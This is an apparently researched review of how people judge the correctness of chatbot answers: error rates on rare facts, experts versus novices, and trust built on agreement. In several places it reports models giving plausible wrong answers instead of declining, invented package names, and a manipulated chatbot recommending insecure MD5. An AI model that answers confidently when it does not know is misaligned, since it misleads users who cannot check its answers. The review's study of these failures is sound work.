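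People usually have some idea of how much effort checking takes and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, and one trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is sensible and requires no ability to recognise errors. But when answers have similar stakes, people have to choose which to check by estimating how likely each one is to be wrong, using the text and their own knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues measured this judgement, and a person who is poor at it will also be poor at choosing what to check.

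Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would find two errors on average. A user with an AUC of 0.59 who checks the 20 most doubtful answers would find about three, if ratings follow bell curves of equal width and every check reveals the truth. Using a score with an AUC of 0.75 to choose which 20 to check would find about five. Being able to look things up helps, but the weak discrimination that makes checking necessary also leads users to spend most of their checks on correct answers.

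Regular users can learn from experience how often a chatbot is wrong on a given kind of task, but only if they check its answers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of the time that AI saves at work, implies that a worker should stop checking only once the error rate is below a certain threshold. The worker has to estimate that rate from drafts they have already checked. Someone who never checks will notice only the errors that are obvious or that cause trouble later, and may conclude from seeing so few that checking is unnecessary. Among Ryser and colleagues' participants, 14% did not know whether a chatbot had ever given them a false answer. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

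## Why do errors fall where users cannot check them?

The wrong answers people notice are an unrepresentative sample of the wrong answers they get. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and could check 60 of the answers, from what they know or with a little effort. The chatbot gets 2% of those 60 wrong and 15% of the other 40. That makes 1.2 errors the user could check and 6 the user could not, so 83% of the errors are uncheckable. If the user catches 90% of the checkable errors, 0.12 of them remain, along with the 6 uncheckable ones, which make up 98% of the errors left.

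This user has found about one error in 60 answers. If they assume that the other 40 are just as good, they will underestimate the error rate there by a factor of about eight.

Errors could concentrate where users can't check them for four reasons. People ask about things they don't know, so they can't check many of the answers. Models make more errors on rare facts, which few users know. Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models. Users or developers also correct the errors they can see, leaving the rest. Correction alone could account for much of the effect. Suppose the chatbot were wrong on 7.2% of both checkable and uncheckable questions, and 40% of its errors were uncheckable. Once the user had caught nine in ten of the checkable errors, 87% of the remaining errors would be uncheckable.

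### What people ask about

People presumably ask about what they don't know, but direct evidence is scarce because chat records contain their questions and not what they already knew. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work, most often to search for legal information. A lawyer who looks up a statute knows a lot of law but presumably not that statute. Such a user can more easily recognize the right kind of answer than tell whether it is correct.

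People also ask for many things they can check. A programmer can run the code, and someone who wants an email reworded can read the result. The share of uncheckable answers must therefore vary greatly between users, and the 40 in 100 above could be far too high or too low for any one of them.

### Rare facts

Kalai and colleagues explain why even a well-trained model should get rare facts wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong, but most people's birthdays appear once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues build on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, then about 20% of similar questions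 will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A model that answers those questions anyway has to guess among 365 dates, so it will get roughly 20% or more of all the questions wrong.

Tests of recent models find the expected decline in accuracy on less popular subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and used a small language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. For the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, such as the Yangtze and the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, the checker found support for 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims, depending on the category. For the least-viewed group, which includes the River Yare, it found support for 50% to 63%. The size of this gap depends on the checker. When it could also use Wikipedia search results, it approved fewer claims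 about the popular subjects, and the gap shrank from 14–25 percentage points to 8–14.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. One GPT model was wrong 10.9% of the time when neither scientist was among the most famous 1%, and 5.1% of the time when at least one was.

Errors now come mainly from models failing to recall information they have stored, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 such facts by giving them the text that leads up to each fact and letting them complete it. They then asked about each fact in four ways, and counted it as known only if the model usually got all four questions right. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed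 fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages counted as known, compared with 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

When a model can't retrieve a fact, it may say so or give a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a difficult test of knowledge across many fields, found that models differ greatly in how often they do each. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. When they didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time, instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about half of the test. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of the test. Yona and colleagues argue that developers have reduced factual errors mainly by getting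 models to store more facts, and much less by making them better at recognising what they don't know.

These tests mostly cover models that answer from memory. A chatbot that searches the web should do better on rare facts if it can find them online.

Researchers have some of the same trouble as users in checking answers about obscure subjects, because they need to know the right answer to mark one. Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects with very short Wikipedia pages, so their test misses the most obscure ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using concepts that do not exist, so any confident description is wrong. It reports that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

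Rarity doesn't explain every error. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to match phrases in medical text to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. They invented codes for common concepts almost as often as for rare ones (the correlation was −0.04). However, the study measured how common a concept is in hospital discharge summaries, and even a common illness may seldom appear next to its code in a model's training text. Users would also struggle to catch these errors, because a doctor who knows an illness well is unlikely to know its code by heart.

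*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, by the popularity of their subjects. The model was wrong on 95% of the least popular subjects and 48% of the most popular. Errors that drew on something the model had learned about the subject made up 14% of answers on the most popular subjects but 1% on the least popular. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors could be a substantial part of what they see.

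### Questions that are hard for people

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the most detailed study of how models' errors relate to what people find difficult. The researchers tested 32 models, all now obsolete, from three families: OpenAI's GPT (from GPT-3 to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open project. They used five types of task and rated how hard each question is for humans from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people they expected to get it wrong.

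| Task | Example | Human difficulty | What the difficulty score is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | Add 24427 and 7120 | 35 | Number of carries |
| **Anagrams** | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50 | Number of letters |
| **Geography** | Name the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92 | Obscurity of the city |
| **Science** | Choose what shining a light through a diamond can do | 37 | People's ratings |
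| **Transforming text** | Shorten each keynote in an agenda by 15 minutes and move everything else up | 55 | Length of the text and amount of change |

To set the difficulty scale, they ran a study in which people, mostly non-experts, attempted some of the tasks and judged how difficult they were. They collected about 4.2 million answers from the models, using 15 phrasings for each question, and classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer was a refusal, an evasion or text that did not answer the question. In nearly every case, models gave fewer correct answers as tasks got harder for people.

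In a second study, people marked the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct. They could recognise which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to those questions, even though the models got more of them wrong. Someone who trusted answers to easy questions more than answers to hard ones, without reading any of them, would have had an AUC above 0.5.

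The study also found that training models to follow instructions replaced many non-answers with plausible wrong answers. The earliest GPT-3 models often gave non-answers. Few of these were admissions of ignorance, but any reader could see that the model had failed. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost disappeared. Claude 4.5 Haiku often declined to answer in *AA-Omniscience*, which suggests that this change was not inevitable.

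Other studies find a weaker link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee, with records of 10,000 solvers for each puzzle. The correlation between how hard people found a word and how often a model missed it was between 0.28 and 0.42. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of marking pupils' short answers, found that models could mark poorly where human markers agreed and well where they disagreed. But markers often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, which is a rather different kind of difficulty.

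Manrique and colleagues graded some of their questions on Colombian law by complexity, and models did best on the middle level. The lowest level included questions about whether a given legal norm exists or which authority has jurisdiction. These questions require little reasoning but depend on a specific fact, which may appear rarely in a model's training text.

### Failures on easy questions

Models also get easy questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues found almost no difficulty level at which models made no errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

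Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested whether later models still had such failures. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, most of them simple, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Those faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks, but the leading models of January 2025 still made real mistakes. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Another asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus.

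A careful reader could catch either mistake without special knowledge. But these failures were uncommon. OpenAI's o1 got an average of 0.75% of the text questions wrong, and most of the other large models got between 1% and 4% wrong. Error rates on rare facts are many times higher, so failures on easy questions weaken the pattern but don't reverse it. These failures matter most to people who ask many easy questions and no longer read the answers carefully.

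### Solving and checking

Models' errors on hard questions matter more because people cannot easily check the answers. Zhou and colleagues found only two sets of questions where people accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the model to be safe to use: easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. They attribute this to how easy those answers are to verify.

Solving and checking can take very different amounts of work. Hardly anyone could solve the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg", which had a difficulty of 97, but anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can tick off the letters. The question about Toronto takes the same knowledge to check as to answer, because confirming that a city is the largest within 27 km means ruling out all the others. People usually check a sum by doing it again, which is quick with two short numbers, but few people would do it with two 80-digit numbers.

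Many factual questions fall between the anagram and the Toronto question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Someone with no idea would have to start from the club, but if a chatbot suggests Oasis, they can look up the band's early history, which is a shorter search whether or not the suggestion is right. Some people may also recognise the correct name without being able to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found the same in models, which could often pick out answers in multiple-choice form that they had failed to recall. But recognition only helps people who have come across the fact before, and few people have if the fact is rare.

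The difficulty of a question therefore only partly indicates how risky it is to rely on the answer. A hard question whose answer can be tested, such as a coding problem that comes with tests, may be safer than a simple-sounding question about an obscure river.

### Which errors get corrected

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing a failure of some kind, and in 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Among the ten most common uses, software development was the most strongly associated with failures that users visibly reacted to. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because the results are easy to verify and many of the users are experts.

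Users may notice a failure without saying so. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%.

They also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but almost any failure would have counted as invisible, because no user replied to the new answers. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether developers have removed visible errors faster than invisible ones.

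Models that write code sometimes call for software packages that don't exist. The programmer finds out when the package won't install, unless an attacker has published a harmful one under the invented name. This kind of error has persisted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, compared with 3.6% for the best model of 2024. If developers were removing the errors that users can see, this one should have been among the first to disappear. There is better reason to think that users correct visible errors themselves, because a programmer will replace a package that won't install whether or not the next model improves.

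### When different models make the same mistake

Recent models make few errors on standard textbook knowledge. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave five models from different companies 100 multiple-choice questions in both English and Turkish. They wrote half of the questions themselves so that the models could not have seen them before. Of the 1,000 responses, 977 were correct, and the 23 errors fell on only 12 questions.

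Models do much worse when the knowledge is local and the answer is free text. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on Colombian law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. The answers still responded to the question, so a reader without legal training would have had little reason to doubt them.

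The genetics study gives some reason to doubt that asking a second chatbot would help a user who can't check an answer. Five of its questions had more than one wrong response, and in each case all the wrong responses gave the same option. Three of these questions had only two wrong responses each, which could have come from one model answering incorrectly in both languages. The other two had five each, so at least three of the five models must have got each one wrong.

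One of these two asked for the smallest human chromosome. Every wrong response gave chromosome 22. This is the traditional answer, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 is smaller. A user who checked the answer against an old textbook would have found support for the mistake.

The other question was about a woman whose mother carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and who therefore had a one-in-two chance of carrying it herself. She had three unaffected sons. A carrier has a one-in-eight chance of having three unaffected sons, whereas a non-carrier is almost certain to, so the chance that she is a carrier falls to

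(1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Anyone who knows the method can check this in a minute, but to someone who doesn't, 1/9 looks just as plausible as another fraction.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they chose the five questions after seeing the results. The wrong options may also not have been equally tempting, since chromosome 22 is the natural guess for anyone who knows that chromosomes are numbered roughly by size. But a larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that models tend to give the same wrong answers. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The models tested agreed substantially more often, and more accurate models agreed more.

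In the invented example, a second chatbot that was wrong on 15% of such questions, independently of the first, would probably repeat none of the six uncheckable errors. If it had learned the same outdated facts and shortcuts as the first and repeated three of the errors, the user would see two chatbots agree on three wrong answers.

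## How much does knowing the subject help?

If errors concentrate where users can't check them, users who know more about the subject should catch more of them. But a user's knowledge can mean how much they think they know, how well they do on a test, or whether they can verify an answer. The first two may not match, and users can sometimes verify answers they couldn't have produced themselves, by redoing a sum, running a program or spotting a contradiction. A study that measures one of these kinds of knowledge may provide little evidence about the others.

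### What people think they know

After the ratings, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants what share of similar questions they would get right in each of the ten exam topics. Median estimates ranged from 30% for topics such as high-school physics to 45% for topics such as world history. Among people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, those who estimated above 50% on a topic had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for those who estimated below 50%. The Bayes factor, which compares the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none, was less than 1, so the data did not support a difference. Calibration errors were also nearly the same (0.289 and 0.292), and self-rated expertise made no difference with PaLM 2 either.

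Real knowledge might still help. Someone who expects to get 55% on an exam topic is hardly an expert, and people made these estimates after 40 hard questions, which may have lowered the confidence of better-informed people as much as anyone else's. But a user's feeling of knowing a topic seems to be a poor reason to trust their judgment of an answer.

The participants' own answers are better evidence of what they knew. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right only about 20% of the time, so they knew something about the subject. Overall, they did slightly worse than the models alone, getting 51% right with GPT-3.5's help (the model got 52%) and 45% with PaLM 2's (the model got 47%).

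When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people became better at telling which answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't supply the right one, but it is useful to someone who can look it up or leave the question open.

### When the knowledge is missing

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), people ranging from undergraduates to professors used three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4, for help with proving theorems. Before each problem, participants rated from 0 to 6 how sure they were that they could solve it alone. They then rated the correctness of every reply. Some people who had rated their confidence 3 or lower marked wrong replies "completely correct".

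The mathematician William Hart refuted three of these replies in a few lines each. One got the degree of a polynomial wrong by one. Another relied on a claim about divisibility by 4 that fails when a certain number is odd. The third assumed that a matrix must stay the same when its rows and columns are swapped. Collins and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were or compare them with the mistakes of more confident participants, so we can't judge from these examples how much confidence matters.

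Novices may also not notice that anything needs questioning. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data analysis or design use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts about films or cars. Three researchers with experience in chart design examined the 178 charts. They judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely informative, and found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart, such as missing units and truncated axes. The novices rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5 and made only three attempts to verify the data. One called a chart "clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws.

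Two participants got line charts of film budgets and takings over time that were almost identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one person and added them up for the other, without telling either of them. Someone who has worked with such data knows that a yearly total can rise simply because studios release more films, and would ask which figure the chart showed, but a novice would have no reason to ask.

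The charts had many flaws, but participants rarely drew false conclusions from them. After each session, participants wrote down three to five things they had learned from the charts, and only 11 of these statements, roughly 4% to 6%, were factually wrong. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems. Lee and colleagues did not give the same tasks to experts, who might also have missed some flaws while busy with them.

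### Supplying the missing fact

If people miss errors only because they lack a fact, they should catch the errors once they are given it. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Else Do I Need to Know?* with 95 online workers and a small language model. Each question required two pieces of information to answer. One question asked for the non-Swedish actress in the film *The Light Between Oceans*, and the model answered Alicia Vikander. The Wikipedia paragraph about the film doesn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, so a reader who doesn't already know this can't tell that the answer is wrong.

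Every participant judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One group saw only a paragraph like the one about the film, and another also saw a background paragraph containing the missing fact. A third group saw useful background for some questions and related but inconclusive background for others. The table adds the AUC implied by each pair of rates.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | AUC |
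|---|---|---|---|
| **No background** | 89% | 61% | 0.64 |
| **Useful background every time** | 88% | 47% | 0.71 |
| **Mixed group, useful background** | 93% | 53% | 0.70 |
| **Mixed group, background that didn't help** | 74% | 60% | 0.57 |

The useful background reduced false acceptances without making people reject more right answers, so it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But they still accepted 47% of the wrong answers, even though the background contained the decisive fact. A fourth group, which saw the decisive sentences highlighted, accepted 46%. Missing facts therefore explain only about a quarter of the original false acceptances. The rest presumably came from people who didn't read the background closely or didn't connect it with the answer.

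Background also seemed to make people more confident in their mistakes. Their average confidence rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale when their judgments were wrong, and from 4.05 to 4.49 when they were right. Neither rise was statistically significant under the stricter threshold that Goyal and colleagues used because they ran many tests. If the rise for wrong judgments is real, people who still get the answer wrong after reading the evidence are less likely to look further.

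### What learners already know

Researchers can measure the effect of knowledge by comparing people's judgments of a model's answers with the answers they would give without the model. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary-school pupils judged a robot's ChatGPT-generated answers to maths questions. Most could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and pupils who answered a question correctly themselves were better at spotting an error in the robot's answer. The undergraduates whom Zhu and colleagues screened for mathematical ability also did well, with an AUC of about 0.84.

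People who are still learning a subject do much worse. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Tiffany Li and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to 177 participants. The participants also had an online textbook and search engines, and they could earn a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under every reply. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but most evidently believed what they read, because those who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group that saw none.

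Performance on the practice problems dropped more among learners who knew less statistics beforehand. However, the announcement lists only experience with chatbots, being a native English speaker, and lower trust in the chatbot as predictors of who reported errors, not prior knowledge. Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they knew. This saves time for people who know the subject, but beginners notice few conflicts, and those with mistaken beliefs will check correct replies that contradict them.

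### Physicians who knew the right answer

The clearest measurement of how experts use their knowledge comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians, most with at least four years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not reveal in the invitations that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

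With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician had worked out the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%, 95% interval 51% to 78%) and gave it up in the other 17, about a third.

Their reading of the cited passages largely predicted whether they kept their own answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues describe a typical misleading passage as one that concerns the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

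The citations may not have caused the physicians to defer to CORA. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already unsure of their own answer may have read the passages more generously. The size of the difference is also uncertain because there were only 48 decisions.

The same ratings show that physicians can get useful information from sources. For 192 questions, three physicians each judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer. CORA was right 93% of the time when the majority found at least one supporting passage and 66% of the time when it found none. This implies an AUC of about 0.70, well above the 0.59 for lay readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The comparison overstates how well a single physician would do, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. The questions also differed. Still, the result suggests that knowing how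 to read the evidence helps, even though physicians with this skill missed the most damaging errors.

### What experience adds

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

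The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, physicians got about 62% of those right. Some never looked at the recommendation, so the share of errors they caught may be lower. The first group had correct advice, so part of the drop may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial had no group working alone and no record of each physician's answer before seeing the advice, so it can't separate these two effects.

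An older experiment compared radiologists with different levels of experience, though their advice came from a simulated AI system, not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, respectively, when it was wrong.

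The groups therefore performed almost equally well except when the advice was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with accurate advice would learn little about who could catch the system's mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

### Programmers and the check they can run

Programmers can verify an answer by running the code, a kind of check that physicians mostly lack. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who write programs, more than half reported running AI-generated code to evaluate it. The methods respondents used to verify code varied little with experience, but those with less than about four years' experience trusted the AI's ability more than their own, while more experienced respondents trusted their own ability more.

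*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) planted small bugs, such as a changed operator or number, in code that an AI system wrote for 917 programming students. Across 2,636 sessions, the success rate was 89.6%, though this is not a detection rate because it also covers code without planted bugs. The students still clearly did better than Li's statistics learners, whose practice scores fell by about half. A wrong operator tends to make a program give a visibly wrong result, which can't happen with a false statement about statistics.

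Running code reveals only the faults that affect what the programmer tests, so a program can work and still be easy to attack. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on such flaws. In one, 47 people using an OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. In another, with 76 participants, a manipulated ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure method, and neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on it. AI help doesn't always make code less secure, though. Of two further experiments, one found only marginal differences in security and the other found an improvement on the harder of two problems.

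Experience seems to improve checking habits somewhat. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that those with more years of experience read AI-generated code more carefully, but the correlation was only 0.27. Developers who read more carefully less often accepted code that later proved buggy (a correlation of −0.53). Only a quarter of respondents thoroughly read every line before running the code, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code in which they later found a subtle bug. These results are self-reported, so they leave out bugs the developers never discovered.

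### At the edge of the field

Experts also know some parts of their field less well than others, and models make more errors in those parts. From Chanda and colleagues' counts, we calculated that the physicians' prior answers were right in 73% of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, but in only 52% of the 92 where it was wrong.

In the other 44 of those 92 decisions, both CORA and the physician started out wrong, and none of these physicians ended with the right answer. So the physicians finished with the right answer on 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%. We can break this down as

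share of errors corrected = share where the expert knows the answer × share of those where the expert keeps it = 0.52 × 0.65 = 0.34

More training should raise the first factor, but the second also depends on how convincing the wrong answer is and how much the expert trusts the system. The second factor may be lower in ordinary practice, because these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, while a busy doctor who asks the model first has no earlier answer to defend.

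*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* looked at blood disorders that many physicians seldom see. When the model's response was biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. We can't infer from this how many errors physicians missed, because some unchanged answers may already have been correct and the estimates are extremely imprecise. Physicians were more likely to rate the biased responses neutral or negative, which suggests that they often sensed a problem even when they couldn't improve their diagnosis.

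Experts can also miss errors in familiar material because they know what the text should say. Two of the theorems that Collins and colleagues gave their participants were accidentally misstated. One was presented as covering every whole-number solution of an equation but left out a trivial solution, zero. The experienced mathematicians tended to supply the missing condition from memory and continue as if the statement were correct. Given the faulty wording, GPT-4 either pointed out the zero solution or made clear that it was looking for non-trivial ones.

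When a model is usually right, even users with fairly good judgment may not improve on its accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials in which physicians working with a model did not reliably outperform the model alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 82.6% of the physicians' final answers were correct, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave wrong final answers to 67 questions it had got right. Their involvement was therefore worthwhile only if following a wrong answer from CORA does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

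## Do people judge the answer or its agreement with what they already believed?

Someone who already has an answer in mind can judge a chatbot's answer by checking whether the two match, without reading the explanation. The agreement hypothesis is that users who get no feedback judge mainly in this way. They rate an answer as likely to be correct if it matches their prior answer (what they believed, or would have answered, before seeing it) and as unlikely if it doesn't. In the strictest form, only the match affects the rating, so users rate a matching answer as highly when it is wrong as when it is right.

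Agreement could also affect trust gradually. People may notice how often a source agrees with them, use that to judge how good it is, and then trust it on questions where they have no firm view.

### How agreement builds trust

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) studied how people come to trust an adviser when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, chose the box with more dots and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded adviser name one of the boxes and could revise their choice. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant chose correctly about 71% of the time without advice.

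The study compared people's trust with three simple models of how it might form. The accuracy model uses feedback to track how often each adviser is right. The consensus model has no feedback, so it counts an adviser as right whenever they agree with the participant and wrong otherwise. The confidence model also relies on agreement, but weights it by how sure the participant was. If a participant is 80% sure of "left" and the adviser says "right", the consensus model counts the adviser as wrong, while the confidence model gives them a 20% chance of being right. Under the confidence model, disagreement greatly reduces trust when people feel sure but hardly affects it when they are guessing.

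In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final choice was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual choices. In both groups, advisers who were right 80% of the time influenced people more than advisers who were right 60% of the time. Participants without feedback could evidently judge advisers by how often the advisers agreed with them.

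The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy separately. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy made no detectable difference. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but people still preferred whichever of two equally accurate advisers agreed with them more often.

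The adviser's accuracy had a small effect on how far people without feedback shifted their answers after hearing advice. The confidence model predicts this because people tend to be surer when they are right, so an accurate adviser agrees with them more often on the choices they feel sure about.

The third experiment tested that model directly, using three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. Without feedback, 23 people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they already felt sure. With feedback, a separate group of 25 rated that adviser lowest and preferred the one who tended to agree when they were unsure, whose support was therefore more useful. The confidence model explains only part of this, because it predicted that people without feedback would least trust the adviser who tended to agree when they were unsure, and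 they didn't.

### From advisers to computer models

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked whether people also judge a computer model's accuracy by its agreement with them. In their first experiment, 301 people read profiles of speed daters and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 cases. The researchers set the model's predictions to match the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, while keeping its accuracy at 70% throughout.

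Nobody got any feedback. All three groups then saw the same model predictions on ten cases that people felt unsure about. Past agreement produced a response bias, in that people who had seen the most agreement followed the model more often than those who had seen the least, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate.

In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on the first 20 cases. This figure affected how much people relied on the model afterwards, while past agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect. People who were told 80% still rated the model as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, but they didn't follow it more, and if anything followed it slightly less. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have often disagreed with a model start to doubt their own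 judgment when they learn that it was usually right.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, by contrast, kept favouring the agreeable advisers even with feedback after every choice. The two results may be compatible, since agreement improved people's impression of the source in both studies. But a stated accuracy of 80% is easier to act on than a series of tones that people must use to work out how accurate each of four advisers was.

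A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people were about the cases where they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed. Confidence therefore affects reliance, but in a more complicated way than the confidence model implies.

### When agreement is good evidence

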